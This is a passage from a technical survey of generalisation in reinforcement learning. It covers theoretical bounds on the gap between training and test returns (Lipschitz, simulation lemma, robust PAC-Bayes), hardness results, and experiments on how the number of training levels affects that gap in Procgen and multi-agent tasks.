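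With one parameter, the choice of units does not affect the bound. Expressing friction as a percentage, for example, multiplies W1 by 100 and divides L by 100, so their product is unchanged. With several parameters, the experimenter must decide what change in friction counts as the same distance as, say, one kilogram of load. A poor choice can make the bound much looser, because the single constant L must be large enough for the parameter to which the policy is most sensitive.

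### Where the Lipschitz constant could come from

The simplest approach is to test the policy at several frictions and measure the steepest slope. If the policy scores 0.90 at a friction of 1 and 0.60 at 0.5, and declines steadily in between, the slope is 0.6. This supports the bound of 0.21 only if the return falls no faster at frictions below 0.5. If the cup starts to slip at a friction of 0.4, the return could drop suddenly to zero, and tests within the training range would not have revealed this.

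Noise makes even the slope within the training range hard to measure. If each score has a margin of error of ±0.05, the slope between two friction values 0.1 apart could be wrong by as much as 1. Testing at values further apart reduces this error but may miss a steep drop in score over a narrow range.

An engineer with a differentiable simulator can calculate local slopes from its equations, and the context-enhanced Bellman equation uses such derivatives in training. But calculating slopes only at the training contexts also leaves the slopes in the rest of the range unchecked.

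*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning using Optimal Transport via Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) instead defines a distance between contexts that reflects how the policy performs. The distance between two states is the difference in their immediate rewards plus γ times the Wasserstein distance between their next-state distributions, which is computed using this same distance between states. Averaging over the initial states gives the distance between two contexts. If the context affects only the initial state, the policy's returns in two contexts differ by at most this distance, so L is 1.

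Huang and colleagues note that this distance is generally hard to compute exactly, and they often use a substitute. When the context is a position, the obvious substitute, straight-line distance, can mislead. In their U-shaped maze, two goals on opposite sides of a wall are close in a straight line, but the agent must travel far to get from one to the other. For this maze, they used the difference between the policy's estimated returns for the two goals. That is reasonable for choosing a sequence of training tasks, which is their purpose, but it would make a bound circular, because calculating the distance would require the test returns.

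### The simulation lemma

A Lipschitz constant can also come from limits on how much the context changes the environment itself. The simulation lemma converts small differences in transitions and rewards into a limit on the difference in return. Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021), in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, state it for two environments with the same states, actions and initial state. For every state and action, the rewards differ by at most ξᵣ and the next-state distributions by at most ξₜ in total variation distance. If the total reward in an episode of H steps is always between 0 and 1, then any policy satisfies

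|J(π, c₁) − J(π, c₂)| ≤ H ξᵣ + H ξₜ.

To see why, we can run the policy in both environments at once, matching their random outcomes as closely as possible. The two runs separate at each step with probability at most ξₜ, so they separate at some point with probability at most H ξₜ. If they separate, their returns differ by at most 1. Otherwise, they visit the same states, and their rewards differ by at most ξᵣ per step.

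If rewards are the same in both environments and an episode lasts 100 steps, a transition difference of 0.001 allows a gap of up to 0.1. A difference of 0.01 allows a gap of up to 1, so the bound no longer excludes any possible outcome.

The second figure is too pessimistic because, as Lobel and Parr (2024) point out in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, the usual proof adds the full transition error at every step, even for runs that have already separated. They show that the two state distributions still overlap by at least (1 − ξₜ)ᵗ after t steps. For whole episodes with a total reward of at most 1, the same argument limits the gap to 1 − (1 − ξₜ)ᴴ.

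| Transition difference per step | Gap after 100 steps, simple bound | Gap after 100 steps, overlap bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.003 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.99 |

A gap of 0.63 can occur. Suppose a robot arm never drops the cup in training but has a 1% chance of dropping it at each step in testing. If it gets a reward of 1 for holding the cup through all 100 steps, its expected return falls from 1 to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If it instead gets 0.01 for each step on which it holds the cup, it loses only about 0.37, because it usually collects some reward before dropping the cup.

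When the reward can be as high as 1 at every step, the highest possible return also grows with the episode length H, so the simple bound grows with H² instead of H. The version for discounted rewards grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ). With a discount factor of 0.99, a transition difference of 0.01 and identical rewards, it bounds the gap at 99, when the highest possible return is 100. Lobel and Parr's bound is 49.7, and they construct a pair of environments whose gap equals their bound.

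The lemma also implies that a policy that is optimal in one environment has regret in the other of at most twice the bound, since the lemma applies once to this policy and once to the policy that is optimal there. With a transition difference of 0.001 and 100 steps, the regret is at most 0.2. Malik and colleagues conclude that generalisation is easy if transitions and rewards differ by much less than 1/H, because a good policy for any one environment is then nearly as good in the others.

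Suppose that changing the friction by δ changes every next-state distribution by at most κδ. The lemma then gives a Lipschitz constant of L = κH. For L to be 0.6 with 100 steps, κ would have to be 0.006, so lowering the friction by 0.1 could change each next-state distribution by at most 0.0006. Few physical systems would satisfy this. In a deterministic simulator, the slightest change in friction can move the arm to a slightly different position. Two distributions that put all their probability on different positions have a total variation distance of 1, even if the positions are only a micrometre apart, so the lemma gives no useful guarantee.

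### Measuring changes in transitions by distance

Using the Wasserstein distance for transitions as well avoids this problem. In *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Qian, Storkey and He (2026) derive such a bound for what they call the rational risk gap. They define the loss at each step as the value of the best action minus the value of the policy's action, assuming optimal play afterwards. In the test environment, the expected sum of these losses over an episode equals the policy's regret. In training, they average the same losses over the states the agent visited in T episodes. The rational risk gap is the difference between these two totals, so it is closer to the extra regret defined earlier than to a fall in return.

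They split this gap into an extrinsic part, which comes from the change of environment, and an intrinsic part, which comes from learning from a finite number of episodes with a policy that keeps changing. This resembles the division into a shift part and a sampling part, but their samples are episodes in one training environment instead of contexts. For initial-state distributions ρ and ρ′ and transition functions T and T′ in training and testing, the extrinsic part is at most

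Lₛ H W1(ρ, ρ′) + Lₛ (Lₚ + 1) H² W1(T, T′).

Lₛ limits how fast the value of a state changes with distance, and Lₚ limits how much a change in transitions adds to the distance between the two state distributions at each step. W1(T, T′) is the largest Wasserstein distance, across all states and actions, between the two next-state distributions. Suppose both constants are 1, episodes last 100 steps and rewards are at most 1 per step. A change of 0.001 in where each action leads then contributes up to 20, when the highest possible return is 100. The bound on the whole gap counts the extrinsic part twice, once for the best action and once for the policy's action.

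Some of the assumptions that Qian and colleagues describe as reasonably mild are demanding. They assume that nearby states have similar values, which fails at the edge of a table, where a small shift can make an object fall. They also assume that differences between the two environments add up from step to step rather than multiply. This rules out systems in which a small difference grows rapidly, such as a cup balanced on its rim. Without this assumption, the bound could grow much faster than H². States from different training episodes must also be independent, although each episode influences the policy used in the next. Finally, the policy must change very little between episodes, and a small change in the policy must have a limited effect on the states it visits.

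The intrinsic part of the bound is often too large to be useful. One of its terms, which depends on the number of episodes, contributes

6H² √[ln(4H/δ) / (2T)]

to the bound on the whole gap, where T is now the number of training episodes. With 100 steps, δ = 0.01 and a million episodes, this is 138, more than the highest possible return. Another term allows for changes in the policy during training and does not shrink however many episodes the agent completes. A third depends on the complexity of the value functions the agent could learn.

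They tested whether the gap changed in the directions the theory suggests, using DQN agents in two simple grid worlds, but did not calculate the bound for a trained agent. In Taxi, the agent collects a passenger and drives to a destination. In Cliff Walking, it has to reach a goal without stepping off a cliff, which carries a 100-point penalty. During training, the environment replaced the agent's actions with random ones at a probability between 0% and 70%. It replaced none during testing. In both games, the gap grew as the probability of replacement rose.

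This matches the theory, but it does not show that returns fell. Removing the random actions makes both games easier, so an agent might score higher in the tests and still have more regret. In Cliff Walking, for example, staying away from the edge makes sense when some steps are random, but the detour is unnecessary once the random steps stop.

The theory also suggests that penalising large network weights should reduce the gap by making the value functions less complex. The table shows the results with 10% random actions in training, averaged over five runs.

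| Strength of the penalty | Gap in Taxi | Gap in Cliff Walking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 ± 22.9 | 206.7 ± 26.5 |
| 10⁻³ | 15.1 ± 5.7 | 150.1 ± 18.1 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 17.2 ± 5.7 | 204.5 ± 24.5 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 27.0 ± 25.0 | 167.8 ± 12.8 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 19.3 ± 6.8 | 206.7 ± 46.3 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 16.2 ± 5.6 | 162.7 ± 16.8 |

The strongest penalty gave the smallest gap in both games, but a penalty 10,000 times weaker did almost as well. A penalty that weak should hardly affect the network's complexity, which suggests that much of the variation in the table is noise. Qian and colleagues also found smaller gaps with domain randomisation, which varies the environment during training.

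### Distributionally robust PAC-Bayes control

Majumdar and colleagues extend PAC-Bayes control to any test distribution that is close enough to the training distribution. They measure closeness by an f-divergence, which is the average under p of f(q(c)/p(c)), for a convex function f with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(x) = x ln x gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of q from p. If the f-divergence is at most B, then

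expected cost under q ≤ B + average under p of f*(cost),

where f*(y) is the largest value of xy − f(x) over all x. For the KL divergence, f*(y) is exp(y − 1).

This form can never guarantee a success rate above 63%, which is a serious defect. Suppose a policy never fails, so its cost is always 0, and the test distribution is identical to the training distribution, so B is 0. The bound on the cost is still exp(−1), or about 0.37.

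Majumdar and colleagues therefore use a tighter inequality, due to Donsker and Varadhan:

expected cost under q ≤ B + ln(average under p of exp(cost)).

For a policy that never fails, this gives B, which is better but still too high. A finite KL divergence means that q contains no contexts outside the support of p, so a policy that never fails under p cannot fail under q either. Multiplying the cost by a positive number λ before applying the inequality, and dividing the result by λ, removes the remaining error:

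expected cost under q ≤ [B + ln(average under p of exp(λ × cost))] / λ.

When the cost is always 0, the right-hand side is B/λ, which approaches 0 as λ increases.

In the running example, the KL divergence of q from p is 0.3 ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.2) = 0.583. Suppose the cost, defined as 1 minus the return, is 0.1 on every easy level and 0.5 on every hard level. The true cost under q is then 0.38.

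| Form of the bound | Bound on test cost | Guaranteed test return |
|---|---|---|
| KL form with exp(cost − 1) | 1.03 | None |
| Donsker–Varadhan form | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| The same with λ = 5.6 | 0.38 | 0.62 |

The last bound is exact because a test distribution could raise the cost only by making hard levels more common. If the experimenter knew only that the average cost under p was 0.18, the guaranteed return would be about 0.33, because the bound would have to allow for the possibility that the policy always fails on some levels and that the test distribution favours them.

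The final guarantee combines two steps. An ordinary PAC-Bayes bound limits the cost under p, and a second calculation finds the highest test cost compatible with that limit and B. For costs of 0 or 1, the second step is equivalent to choosing the best λ.

Majumdar and colleagues tested the method on their simulated wheeled robot. Most obstacles in training were small, while those in the tests had radii drawn uniformly from 0.1 to 1.1 metres, which made the average radius 0.11 metres larger. The KL divergence between the training and test distributions was 0.0819. For comparison, they trained policies on the test distribution and calculated ordinary PAC-Bayes guarantees for them.

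| Training environments | Guaranteed success despite the shift | True test success | Guaranteed success when trained on the test distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 72.4% | 91.9% | 83.0% |
| 1,000 | 76.2% | 92.0% | 86.2% |
| 5,000 | 80.3% | 91.8% | 89.0% |
| 10,000 | 81.5% | 92.0% | 90.4% |

Training on smaller obstacles hardly affected the robot's performance, since policies trained on the test distribution also succeeded about 92% of the time. The shift mainly weakened the guarantee. The robot failed in about 5.5% of environments from its training distribution, and the bound has to cover every test distribution within the limit, including those that concentrate on courses where the robot crashes. Even unlimited training data would therefore raise the guarantee only to about 83%.

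The KL divergence is still a better measure here than total variation. A KL divergence of 0.0819 allows a total variation distance of up to 0.20. With 5,000 training environments, the failure rate on the training distribution was guaranteed to be at most 7.0%, so a total variation bound would guarantee only about 73% success under the shift, while the KL bound guarantees 80.3%. The KL bound is tighter because it limits how much more common a rare failure can become.

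### How the experimenter would know the limit

The divergence in the obstacle experiment was known because the researchers chose both distributions. An engineer about to deploy a robot usually does not know it. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025) face the same problem in *Pessimism Principle Can Be Effective*, where their method assumes a known upper bound on the distance between training and test transitions. They suggest asking domain experts, estimating the bound from a small amount of test data, or using the largest possible value, which is 1 for total variation. The last option is always valid but very conservative.

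Estimating the limit can take less work than testing the policy. For example, engineers could measure the friction of 200 kitchen tables without putting a robot in any of the kitchens, or even training one. Because friction is a single parameter, 200 measurements give a reasonable estimate of the Wasserstein distance. The KL divergence is harder to estimate because a rare context can make it infinite. If 1% of kitchen tables are wet and no training table was, the divergence is infinite, but a sample of 50 kitchen tables has a 61% chance of containing no wet ones.

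If the bound on the gap is correct, it can also be used to choose a policy. Zhang and colleagues calculate a lower bound on each policy's test return and deploy the policy with the highest one. They prove that this policy's regret is at most the largest amount by which the lower bound underestimates any policy's return. A tighter lower bound therefore gives a better guarantee, as long as it never exceeds the true return. The guarantee doesn't apply to a policy chosen by its average return over randomised training environments, because that average may overstate the test return.

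### Which bound to use

The right choice depends mainly on what the experimenter knows about the test contexts.

| Available knowledge | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Test frequencies and the policy's return for each type of context | Reweighting, with no need for a bound | Test return of 0.62 |
| The range of returns and a limit on total variation | Range × total variation | Shift part of at most 0.20 with a range of 0.4 |
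| A sample of training contexts and a limit on the KL divergence | Robust PAC-Bayes bound | 80.3% guaranteed success with 5,000 environments |
| The distance to new test contexts and a credible Lipschitz constant | L × W1 | Shift part of at most 0.21 |
| Limits on the differences in transitions and rewards | Simulation lemma | Gap of at most 0.1 for a difference of 0.001 over 100 steps |

For test contexts outside the support of p, only the last two methods can give a useful guarantee, and both depend on assumptions that data from p cannot confirm. The simulation lemma suits short episodes with noisy transitions. For longer episodes or deterministic physics, a Lipschitz constant measured over a range that includes the test contexts is more likely to give a useful bound.

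As with the bounds for a shared distribution, direct tests may give a tighter guarantee than any of these bounds. Running one episode in each of 38 contexts drawn from q guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the true test return is no more than 0.20 below the measured average.

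## When generalisation is impossible or costly in theory

The bounds in the last two sections limit how much worse a policy does in testing than in training, but they do not guarantee that an agent can find a good policy. In some families of environments no agent can find one, and in others finding one takes an impractical amount of experience.

Suppose an agent has to open locked doors, each with ten buttons, only one of which works. It presses one button per door and gets a reward of 1 if the door opens. The manufacturer picked the right button for each door at random. An agent that can read the doors' serial numbers could memorise the right buttons for 500 training doors and score 1 on all of them, but it would average 0.1 on new doors, a gap of 0.9. Training on five million doors would not help, because their right buttons give no information about the right button for a new door.

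Ye and colleagues use a similar family to prove that regret compared with tailored policies can be unavoidable. Any policy's average regret is at least 1 minus the probability of the most common answer. For the doors, this minimum is 0.9. If 60% of doors opened with the same button, training could reveal which one, and the minimum would fall to 0.4.

Kirk and colleagues think the definition of a contextual MDP is almost certainly too general to support any guarantee about learning. The most common extra assumption is that training and test contexts come from the same distribution. This is not enough, because the doors example satisfies it. The environments must also have something in common that an agent can learn.

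### Similar environments that are hard to learn

Malik and colleagues examine a natural candidate for this common structure, which they call Weak Proximity. As in the simulation lemma, all the environments have the same states and actions, and their rewards and next-state distributions can differ only by limited amounts. Weak Proximity also requires that a single policy's return from the initial state be within α of the best possible in every environment.

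Generalisation is easy if both limits are much smaller than 1/H. But once either is about 1/H, finding a good policy can take exponentially many queries (single steps of experience), even if α is zero.

In the proof, the shared policy is one route through a binary tree. The agent starts at the root and goes left or right at each step. Only the rewards differ between environments. A tree with 100 levels has about 560 trillion branches halfway down. One of these branches contains the shared route, which gives a total reward of 1 in every environment. Each of the others contains a decoy route that also gives a total reward of 1, but the decoys' positions change from one environment to the next. The reward is spread over roughly the last 29 steps, at about 0.034 per step, so the reward for any one step differs between environments by at most about 0.034.

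A single environment is fairly easy to solve. The agent picks any branch, searches about 2 million states to find where the rewards begin, and follows them to the bottom. It earns the maximum reward of 1, but almost certainly on a decoy route, which yields close to zero on average in the other environments. To do well in all of them, the agent has to find the one branch where the rewarded route is the same in every environment, and the other branches contain no information about where that branch is.

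Malik and colleagues put the number of queries at about 2ᴴ for two actions. For this tree, 2 to the power H/2 looks closer, because an agent that has found one decoy can check each remaining branch with a single query. With 100 levels, that is still hundreds of trillions of queries. The agent needs this many even if sampling environments does not count towards the total and it can query any state without travelling to it.

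A difference of 1/H per step can add up to the whole return over H steps. Small differences in transitions can also add up. In a second construction, every environment has the same rewards, but each step on a bad route has a 10/H probability of ending the attempt with nothing. If H is 100 and half the steps are risky, the agent gets through a bad route only about 0.5% of the time.

This result is about how hard it is to find a policy, whereas the simulation lemma compares the returns of one given policy in two environments. The policy that follows the shared route has no generalisation gap. Anyone who knew the route could check that it works in a given environment by running one episode.

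### When a shared policy is enough

Strong Proximity requires the shared policy to come within α of the best possible return from every state, not just the initial one. The tree violates this condition because an agent in a decoy branch needs to take a different route in each environment.

If the environments also share deterministic transitions, the GenRL algorithm can find a good policy without an exponential number of queries. It builds a sequence of actions one step at a time. At each step, it samples new environments, repeats the actions chosen so far and tries every possible next action. It scores each action by adding the immediate reward to an estimate of the best return achievable afterwards, then keeps the action with the highest average score across the environments. In the tree, GenRL would fail at the first step, because left and right both lead to a route worth 1 in every environment.

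For 100 steps, two actions, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula still requires GenRL to sample about 9 million environments at each step. The error bound also includes 3αH, so the shared policy has to be within much less than 1/H of optimal. However, the rewards can differ between environments by any amount. Malik and colleagues conclude that bounding differences in rewards and transitions is the wrong way to measure similarity for this purpose.

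They describe the deterministic case as a toy setting. It excludes any environment with random transitions and any family in which friction, gravity or level layout changes what an action does. They expect the necessary and sufficient condition for efficient generalisation to lie somewhere between Weak and Strong Proximity.

### Uncertainty from limited training contexts

GenRL can sample as many environments as it needs. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) ask how an agent should behave after training on only a few contexts. They imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in each zoo it visits. It can peek through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time, or read a map. In the training zoos, it can learn to read every map perfectly, so ordinary training favours the maps. If it reads only 80% of new maps correctly, the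 policy with the higher training return has the lower test return, and the robot should have learned to peek.

The map shows exactly where the otters are, but the robot is uncertain how to read it, because several ways of reading maps fit the training zoos equally well and give different locations in new ones. Ghosh and colleagues describe this uncertainty as an epistemic POMDP. The agent starts with a prior distribution over possible contextual MDPs and updates it using the training data. Each episode of the epistemic POMDP then takes place in a contextual MDP drawn from the updated distribution, and the agent does not know which one. If the prior is correct, a policy's expected test return equals its expected return in this POMDP.

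The best test policy may therefore need memory or random choices, even if every training environment has an optimal policy that needs neither. Ghosh and colleagues demonstrate this with a guessing game. The agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and chooses one of ten labels. If the guess is wrong, the agent loses 1 point and tries again, up to 20 times. A correct guess ends the episode with no penalty.

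Suppose the agent accurately estimates that a new picture has an 80% chance of being a T-shirt and a 20% chance of being a coat. The table compares four policies.

| Policy | Score if T-shirt | Score if coat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess T-shirt every time | 0 | −20 | −4.0 |
| Guess T-shirt, then any label at random | 0 | −8.8 | −1.8 |
| Guess T-shirt with probability 2/3 and coat with probability 1/3 each time | −0.5 | −2.0 | −0.8 |
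| Guess T-shirt, then coat | 0 | −1 | −0.2 |

The last policy, a process of elimination, is the best possible. The third is the best without memory. It guesses the two labels with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.8 and 0.2, which *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* derives for the game without a limit on guesses. On training pictures, where the agent knows the label, all these policies would guess correctly the first time and score 0, so the training score cannot be used to tell them apart, although their gaps on this picture range from 0.2 to 4.

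In the experiment, a DQN agent trained on 10,000 pictures learned to repeat its first guess. On new pictures, it did worse than two other versions, one that guessed randomly after a mistake and one that ruled out guesses that had already failed, even though all three performed the same in training. Poor exploration did not cause this, because the experimenters had given the agent the result of every possible guess for every training picture.

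Ghosh's 2021 blog post of the same title describes a similar failure in mazes, where an agent that walks into a wall may keep doing so for the rest of the episode. Random moves could free it, but adding the same amount of randomness everywhere can be harmful. Suppose a goal is at either the far left or the far right of a tree with ten levels of choices. The best policy without memory picks a side at random and keeps going that way, so it reaches the goal on half its attempts. If it also took a wrong turn 10% of the time at each later level, it would reach the goal on only 19% of attempts.

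An agent's best action may even be one that is wrong in every possible environment. Suppose each pull of one lever gives a reward of 1 and each pull of another gives −2, but the agent does not know which lever is which. Without memory, its best policy is to pull neither, because a pull of either lever loses 0.5 on average. With memory and enough time, it should try one lever and then keep pulling the one with the positive reward.

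### Training for this uncertainty

Calculating the updated distribution is impractical for something as complex as a video game. Ghosh and colleagues therefore propose an approximation called LEEP, which works as follows:

1. Draw several bootstrap samples of the training levels and train a separate policy on each.
2. Combine the policies by giving each action the highest probability that any of them assigns to it, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
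3. During training, penalise each policy for differing from the combined policy.

If the policies favour different actions in a situation, the combined policy may choose any of several instead of always choosing one. It has no memory, so it cannot take into account which actions have already failed.

Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP with four policies on four Procgen games, using 200 training levels. They compared it with PPO, a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. LEEP had higher test returns in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, a similar return in BigFish, and a smaller gap in all four. With only 50 Maze levels, PPO's test return fell during training to below that of the untrained policy, while LEEP avoided this decline.

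Training several policies without the penalty also beat PPO in Maze, but by less than LEEP, so the improvement did not come only from using more policies. The experimenters tuned the strength of the penalty on Maze, so the results in the other games are stronger evidence. They acknowledge that four policies give only a crude approximation of the agent's uncertainty.

### What pre-training can save

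The regret of 0.9 on the locked doors is unavoidable if the agent gets only one attempt at each. If it can keep trying the same door, it can press each button in turn, failing 4.5 times on average before it finds the right one. Training on other doors does not reduce this number if all ten buttons are equally likely. But if the agent learns in training that manufacturers use only two of the buttons, the average falls to 0.5.

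Ye and colleagues generalise this idea in an algorithm called PCE. During pre-training, it collects a small set of policies so that nearly every environment has a near-optimal policy in the set, and it records the return each policy should get. In the test environment, the agent tries the policy with the highest recorded return and discards it if its returns do not match the recorded one. Over K test episodes, the total regret is at most √(CK), ignoring constants and logarithms, where C is the smallest number of environments that together have a probability of at least 1 − 1/√K.

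Suppose an agent has 10,000 test episodes of ten steps each, in environments with 100 states and four actions. If 20 environments account for 99% of the probability, √(CK) is about 450. Without pre-training, the corresponding figure depends on the numbers of states, actions and steps, and is about 6,300. Ye and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better than √(CK) in the worst case.

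Pre-training may matter much less in the long run, because what the agent learned from it stays fixed while its experience of the test environment keeps growing. "On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL: Provable Benefits and Hardness" proves that, for one broad family of environments, even knowing the exact distribution of environments cannot reduce an agent's total regret by more than a factor of 16 as the number of test episodes tends to infinity. The paper suggests, without proof, that the true factor is close to 1.

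Without practice in the test environment, an agent can at best match the best single policy for the whole family of environments. A third result shows that it can get within ε of that policy's average return if the number of training environments is proportional to (log N)/ε², where N measures the size of the policy class. This is the usual rate for supervised learning. In the locked-door example, however, the best single policy scores only 0.1.

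This result is consistent with Malik and colleagues' tree, in which even a policy that is optimal everywhere takes too much practice to find. The practice Ye and colleagues' algorithm needs in each training environment grows with the square of the number of states, and the number of states in the tree doubles with every level.

When large regret is unacceptable and the agent cannot practise in the test environment, the theory suggests that designers should look for a training environment close to the test environment, instead of training on a diverse set and hoping that the policy generalises.

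### Recorded data without context labels

An offline agent learns only from recorded episodes, so it cannot practise even in its training environments. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove that such data can be misleading without context labels. If unlabelled episodes come from several contexts, their individual steps look exactly like data from a single MDP in which the result of each action is a weighted average over the contexts. A context gets more weight if the policies that produced the data took that action more often there.

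Wang and colleagues give an example with two equally likely contexts and three actions, which could be two types of patient and three treatments. The doctors who produced the records could tell the types apart. They almost always gave treatment A to type 1, with an occasional B, and always gave C to type 2.

| Treatment | Reward for type 1 | Reward for type 2 | Average in the records | True average |
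|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Treatments A and C look perfect in the records because the doctors gave each only to the patients it helped. An offline agent that cannot tell the patient types apart would choose A or C and get an average reward of 0, although B, which looks useless in the records, is the best single choice. More records of the same kind would only make the agent more confident in the wrong answer.

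The proof applies to methods that learn a policy without memory. If each patient received several doses, a method that considers whole episodes could infer the patient's type from the response to earlier doses.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the averaging problem may help explain why an earlier study found that offline methods could generalise worse than imitating the recorded behaviour. In their own example, however, imitation would also score close to 0, because it would nearly always choose A or C.

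The proposed remedy is to label the data by context and evaluate each candidate policy separately in every training context. The first algorithm, PERM, lowers a policy's estimated return in a context if the policy relies on actions that are rare in that context's data, then chooses the policy with the highest average estimate across contexts. The second, PPPO, updates its policy after each context in turn, so it does not have to maintain a separate model for every context.

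For both algorithms, the bound on regret relative to the best single policy has two parts. One shrinks as the number of training contexts grows, and the other depends on how well the records for each context cover the actions of that best policy. Labels alone would therefore not solve the treatment example. No doctor gave B to a patient of type 2, so the records contain no evidence that B works for these patients.

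The number of contexts required can also be large. With ten steps per episode, four actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the formula for PPPO requires about 55,000 training contexts, each with enough recorded episodes, to guarantee a regret of at most 1 out of a possible 10. This guarantee holds with a probability of only two thirds. It also assumes that the training contexts are drawn independently from the test distribution. Existing records may not meet this assumption, for example if hospital records come mainly from the patients who were easiest to recruit.

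## How the number and variety of training environments affect the gap

PPPO's guarantee requires records for 55,000 patients, which few hospitals could supply, but game-playing agents have needed comparable numbers of training levels to close the generalisation gap in practice.

### Counting levels

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured this with CoinRun, the game in which the agent runs right to reach a coin. They trained some agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and others on an unlimited supply, of which each agent saw about 2 million. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, so those with more levels got less practice on each. Some agents used a simple network with three convolutional layers, and others used a deeper network from the IMPALA agent. The table gives the percentage of levels they solved, averaged over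 five runs.

| Training levels | Simple network: training / test | Gap | Deeper network: training / test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 / 66.8 | 33 | 99.4 / 66.6 | 33 |
| 500 | 97.9 / 70.5 | 27 | 99.2 / 80.3 | 19 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 / 75.6 | 17 | 97.8 / 90.9 | 7 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 / 84.0 | 5 | 98.1 / 97.3 | 1 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 / 87.6 | 2 | 98.0 / 97.8 | 0 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 / 90.0 | 1 | 98.1 / 98.3 | 0 |

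With 16,000 training levels, both networks had almost no gap, but the deeper one solved ten percentage points more of the new levels. The simple network's gap fell by 27.7 points between 100 and 8,000 training levels, but only 17.2 of those points came from a higher test score. The other 10.5 came from a lower training score, presumably because the network could no longer memorise every level.

Some games need more training levels than others to close the gap. In a maze game where the agent sees only the nine-by-nine patch of cells around it, agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99% of those but only 87% of new ones. The smallest training set tested that brought the gap below one percentage point had 64,000 mazes.

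Adding training levels can keep raising test return after the gap has closed. In a harder version of CoinRun, with several coins scattered over platforms, agents trained on 25,600 levels averaged a return of 12.2 on both training and new levels. Agents trained on an unlimited supply of levels averaged 15.9 on new levels, 30% more.

Training return in this game fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 16.0 with an unlimited supply. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum. With more levels, an agent is more likely to learn skills that carry over from one training level to another, so it gets better at the training levels too.

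In 2019, Cobbe and colleagues found the same pattern in many of the 16 Procgen games, using training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap, and beyond a certain size, larger training sets also raised the training return.

In one experiment, agents trained on a fixed sequence of levels and advanced only by completing the current level. They became competent at the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. Tests with levels in a random order showed that the agents had learned almost nothing that worked on levels in general.

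In September 2026, Keshari reported modest test returns for eight Procgen games after training agents on 200 levels for 8 million steps, a twenty-fifth as many steps as Cobbe and colleagues used. On new levels, the agents clearly beat random play in five games. In CoinRun, they averaged 5.72 out of 10, compared with 3.28 for random play.

These returns depend heavily on how the agent picks its actions. On new levels of the game Miner, agents averaged 5.93 when they sampled actions from their learned probabilities, but 0.60 when they always took the most probable action, worse than random play (1.17). In FruitBot, always taking the most probable action was slightly better. Curves of test return against number of training levels can therefore be compared between studies only if the agents chose actions in the same way. Keshari checked the code of twelve earlier Procgen projects and found that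 nine evaluated agents without explicitly choosing a rule for picking actions.

### Larger networks

In CoinRun, the deeper network had a higher test score than the simple network at almost every training set size. When trained on 500 levels, the deeper network solved 80% of new levels and the simple network solved 71%. Their training scores were nearly equal, so the deeper network also had a smaller gap. A version with more layers and twice as many channels did better still, but further increases in size brought smaller gains.

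That comparison changed both depth and width. In their Procgen experiments, Cobbe and colleagues varied only the width of the IMPALA network, multiplying its channels by two and by four, which gives roughly 4 and 16 times as many parameters. They lowered the learning rate to match. The wider networks learned faster and got higher returns on new levels, while the simple three-layer network almost completely failed to train. Generalisation bounds that grow with the number of parameters would not predict this improvement.

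### More tasks or more data

When an agent learns from recordings, researchers can vary the amount of data and the number of environments separately. Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024) did this in *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, using recordings of trained agents playing the 16 Procgen games. They first increased the number of levels from 200 to 100,000 while keeping the total at 1 million steps. Test return rose substantially and training return hardly changed. They then kept 200 levels and increased the recordings from 1 million to 10 million steps. Both returns rose slightly, and the gap stayed about the same.

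Two details complicate the first result. With 100,000 levels, 1 million steps is an average of only ten per level, so many levels may have contributed little or nothing. The agents that produced the recordings had also trained on the larger sets of levels, so they may have played in a more general way, which would make their behaviour more useful to copy.

Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues extended the question to teams of agents in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026). They used 28 training tasks and 34 test tasks across four environments. Many of the test tasks involved larger teams or maps than any in training, so they tested extrapolation as well as interpolation.

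| Environment | What the team does | Training tasks | Test tasks | Gain in test return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWARE | Fetches goods in a warehouse | 8, with 2–8 robots | 12, with 16 or 32 robots | 5.4× |
| SMAX | Fights a computer-controlled team | 5, with 3–10 soldiers | 7, with 4–13 soldiers | 3.2× |
| Connector | Links pairs of points without blocking teammates | 10, on grids 12–39 cells wide | 11, on grids 42–72 cells wide | 2.9× |
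| LBF | Joins forces to collect food | 5, with 2–5 agents | 4, with 3–8 agents | 1.3× |

The last column compares training on several tasks with training on one, averaged over three learning methods. The average gain across the four environments is a factor of 3.2.

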